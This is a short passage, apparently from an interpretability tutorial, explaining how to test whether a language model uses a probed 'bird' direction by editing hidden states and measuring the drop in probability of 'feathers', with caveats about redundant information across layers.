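where *m* is the average of $w\cdot x$ over other nouns. This is the smallest change that brings the score for "bird" down to an ordinary level. The probability of "feathers" should fall by more than it does after changes of the same length in random directions.

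If the probability doesn't fall, the model may still use the information. Earlier layers could have copied the meaning to other positions, or the model could rely on a related direction that the edit didn't change. Before concluding that the model doesn't use the information, the researcher should repeat the edit across several neighbouring layers and check that a larger change, such as replacing the whole hidden state with one from the passage about the Church, affects the answer.
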